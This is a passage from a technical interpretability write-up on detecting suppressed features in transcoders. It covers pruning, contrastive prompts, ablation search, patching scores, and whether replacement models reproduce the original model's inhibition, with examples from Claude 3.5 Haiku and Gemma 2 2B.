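Pruning by size did much worse in every family of weights except negative weights from features to outputs. Removing 99% of the weights, which leaves about as many weights as the original model has parameters, did serious damage whichever measure was used.

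The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and in every family the most effective helpful weight scored at least ten times higher than any harmful one. Lower in the ranking, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 48% had a positive average helpfulness, but about 2.4% of all weights would be enough to keep 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% would keep 99%. In this single-layer model, 2.4% is still about 8 million weights. Filtering by effectiveness is therefore a good way to discard connections that do nothing, but it leaves too many to read.

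### What doesn't carry over to large models

The biggest obstacle is the number of pairs. The 30-million-feature transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has about 450 trillion pairs of features, even counting each pair only once. That is too many to test how the loss changes after removing each connection, and Olah and colleagues worry that complete dictionaries may need billions of features. Turner and colleagues say that neither of their measures scales well to the largest models, except perhaps for connections directly to the output.

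In the one-layer model, v is the same on every input because a feature's output goes directly to the token scores without normalisation. Deep models pose a separate problem because a newly active feature's output passes through later layers, where it can switch other features on or off. A feature with little direct effect on the output might switch on another feature with a large effect. An accurate calculation would have to recompute everything that follows, which amounts to rerunning the model with the suppressor removed.

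The one-layer study also has no connections between features, because all its features sit in the same layer and get their inputs from tokens and positions, either directly or through attention. It shows that the formula detects suppression by tokens, but not how common suppression between features is. It also covers suppression through attention only partly. For the weights that determine where the model attends, the researchers assumed that changing the attention pattern wouldn't switch any feature on or off, so suppression that works by drawing attention away from another token still scores zero.

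The formula for Δf also applies to inactive features. For one inactive feature on one prompt, a replacement model provides the contributions, and recomputing the activation takes one subtraction and one comparison with the threshold. Deciding which of the millions of inactive features to test takes much more computation.

### Finding candidates

Swain and Dutta (2026) report in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* that other features can suppress features that support refusals, which is a reason to look beyond the known-entity circuit.

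Contrastive prompts, the closely matched pairs that Ameisen and colleagues used to find the "can't answer" features, are the easiest way to find candidates. The method takes only two runs of the model, so most of the work is in writing a good second prompt, which requires some idea of what the model might have done instead. The method misses any feature that is off on both prompts. For example, if the comparison had been between Michael Jordan and another famous athlete, the "can't answer" features would probably have been off for both. It also doesn't distinguish suppressed features from undriven and displaced ones.

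Searching for features "one ablation away" from firing doesn't require a second prompt, but it does require removing each active feature in turn. The largest Haiku transcoder has an average of 235 active features per token, so a 20-token prompt would need about 4,700 removals. After each removal, the encoder has to recompute millions of pre-activations. Subtracting the removed feature's direct contributions takes much less compute than a full run, but it ignores any effect that passes through other features.

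This search misses features with several sufficient suppressors, like the one with two in the table above. That could be a serious gap, because the dictionaries often split one concept into many similar features. If five known-answer features all inhibit the same target, removing one may leave the other four strong enough to keep it off. Testing every pair would take 11 million removals for the same prompt and still wouldn't be enough for a group of five. Grouping features with similar meanings before removing them would help, but it requires some of the human judgement the search was meant to avoid. The search would also return many features that sit just below their thresholds and switch on after almost any change.

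The remaining method, clean-versus-corrupted patching, ranks features by their likely effect on the answer. The clean prompt produces the behaviour of interest, and the corrupted one changes the correct answer while keeping the format. To patch a feature is to give it, during the clean run, the activation it had in the corrupted run. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, use a fast approximation that scores all features together. In its simplest form, it is

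$$\text{score}_i = \big(a_i^{\text{corrupted}} - a_i^{\text{clean}}\big)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}$$

where L is the log-probability of the correct answer. This gradient starts from the feature's output, so the feature's own threshold doesn't make it zero. In the invented example based on Haiku, a "can't answer" feature has an activation of 0 for Jordan and 3.0 for Batkin. If each unit of activation lowers the log-probability of "Basketball" by 0.5, the feature's score on the Jordan prompt is −1.5, even though it is off there.

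A gradient at a single point can be misleading if small changes there barely affect the answer. Li and Subramani therefore average the gradient over five points between the two prompts. The estimate can still miss an effect that depends on switching on a second inactive feature further along.

They applied the method to Gemma 2 2B with one dictionary per layer, for a total of 425,984 features. Only features whose activation differed between the two prompts received a nonzero score. Each example had 10,700 to 31,100 of these, or 2.5% to 7.3% of the total, and many of them may have been active on both prompts at different strengths. Because thousands of features remain, patching narrows the search mainly by ranking them.

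The rankings didn't generalise well from one example to another. For each example, Li and Subramani selected the top 10% of the scored features and measured what share of them were also selected for at least half of the task's examples. The share averaged 17% over six tasks. It was lowest for logic and science questions, at 2% to 5%, and highest for addition, at 41%. For whole attention heads and MLP blocks, it was at least 91% on every task. Li and Subramani also tested larger dictionaries, with 65,000 features per layer, on three tasks, and the result didn't improve.

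In one task, the model had to complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Its accuracy stayed at 100% when the 256 features common to at least half of the examples were removed, but removing each example's own top features lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that determine the name vary from example to example. Searching for suppressed features by averaging over prompts could therefore discard the ones that matter most on any particular prompt.

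Patching, like contrastive prompts, misses features that are off in both runs, because they score zero. Its results also depend on how researchers treat the error term. Li and Subramani kept the error at its value from the clean prompt, so changes that appeared only in the error received no score. The dictionaries left between 6% and 53% of the variation unexplained, depending on the layer.

They tested whether selected features mattered by setting them to zero, which works for active features but does nothing to one that is already off. Confirming that an inactive feature matters requires switching it on at the strength it had on the corrupted prompt.

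### Whether replacement models suppress the same features as the original

All the contributions and virtual weights between transcoder features come from a replacement model, which may reach the original model's output through different computations. A counterfactual calculated in the replacement model is therefore a prediction about the original model that can be wrong.

Ameisen and colleagues tested such predictions by removing features from the original model. The influence of one feature on another in their graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much removing the first feature affected the second's activation. That is reasonably good, but the graphs contain only active features, so the test provides little evidence about silent ones. The influence score also discards the signs of the connections, so it doesn't distinguish inhibition from excitation.

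Their more general test compared the effects of the same change in both models. One layer later, the direction of the effects was similar, but the squared error was about 40% of what it would have been if the replacement model had predicted no effect. Over more layers, the predicted sizes could become badly wrong. Errors in size matter more for suppression than for most uses of the graphs, because whether a feature crosses its threshold depends on the size of the change as well as its direction.

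Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can introduce inhibition that the original model doesn't have. The original model is a small network that computes the absolute value of each input, using two ReLU neurons per input. A transcoder trained on varied data learned almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of a single point, whose first three inputs are 1 and the rest 0.

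The transcoder learned a new feature that recognises this data point and writes the whole answer. This satisfies the sparsity penalty better, because one active feature replaces three. The features for the three individual inputs changed too, so that they no longer fired on the repeated point. For instance, the feature for the first input might now read

$$x_1 - 0.5\,x_2 - 0.5\,x_3$$

which is 1 when only the first input is on and 0 on the repeated point. (The coefficients are invented.) An analysis of its contributions would find +1 from its own input and −1 from the other two, and would classify the feature as suppressed. In the original network, the corresponding neuron is active and the other inputs have no influence on it. The result resembles feature absorption, except that the feature doing the absorbing represents a single memorised example.

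Olah proposes fixing this by training the transcoder to match the original network's Jacobian, the table of how each output responds to a small change in each input. In the original network, each output responds only to its own input. With the memorised feature, each of the three outputs responds to all three inputs, which reveals the problem. Penalising this mismatch removed the memorised feature, though the individual features remained slightly distorted. Olah presents the result as preliminary and doubts that an exact match would be desirable in real models, where superposition blurs the Jacobian.

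A transcoder feature contributes nothing to the Jacobian on inputs where it is inactive, however far its pre-activation is below the threshold. The penalty can therefore correct the feature's negative weights only through inputs on which the feature fires.

Transcoders can also hide suppression that occurs in the original model. A single-layer transcoder can do this only to a limited extent, because it has to reproduce the result of each step separately. A cross-layer transcoder can skip steps, because its features write to many later layers at once. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this in a toy model that computes a logical function in several steps. The transcoder replaced the chain of steps with a sum of one-step connections that gave the same answers.

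The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, the penalty on an active feature depends on the combined length of all the vectors it writes. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, so its penalty is at most twice that of a feature that writes one such vector to a single layer. Four separate single-layer features would incur four times the penalty of one. If an early feature can predict what a later layer will do, writing the result directly therefore incurs a smaller penalty than representing the steps in between.

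Some shortcuts are intentional, because cross-layer transcoders are meant to merge features that repeat from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues found that the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. But merging can also hide interactions. In their example of a prompt about capital cities, the separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark repeatedly reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph didn't show.

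The same could happen to inhibition. Suppose a model has a "can't answer" feature that is on by default and that known-answer features suppress. A cross-layer transcoder could instead learn an early feature that fires only on unfamiliar names and writes the apology directly into later layers. The outputs would be the same on ordinary prompts. But for Jordan, the replacement model's feature would be off because nothing activated it, rather than because other features suppressed it, and no calculation of Δf within the replacement model would recover the inhibition.

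The toy model shows only that this kind of error is possible. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* adds preliminary evidence from real language models, where the two kinds of transcoder sometimes produced sharply different accounts of the same behaviour. Intervening in the original model can show which account is right. If the apology depended only on an early feature for unfamiliar names, activating known-answer features later in the model shouldn't prevent it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, activating them did prevent the apology, which favours the suppression account in that case.
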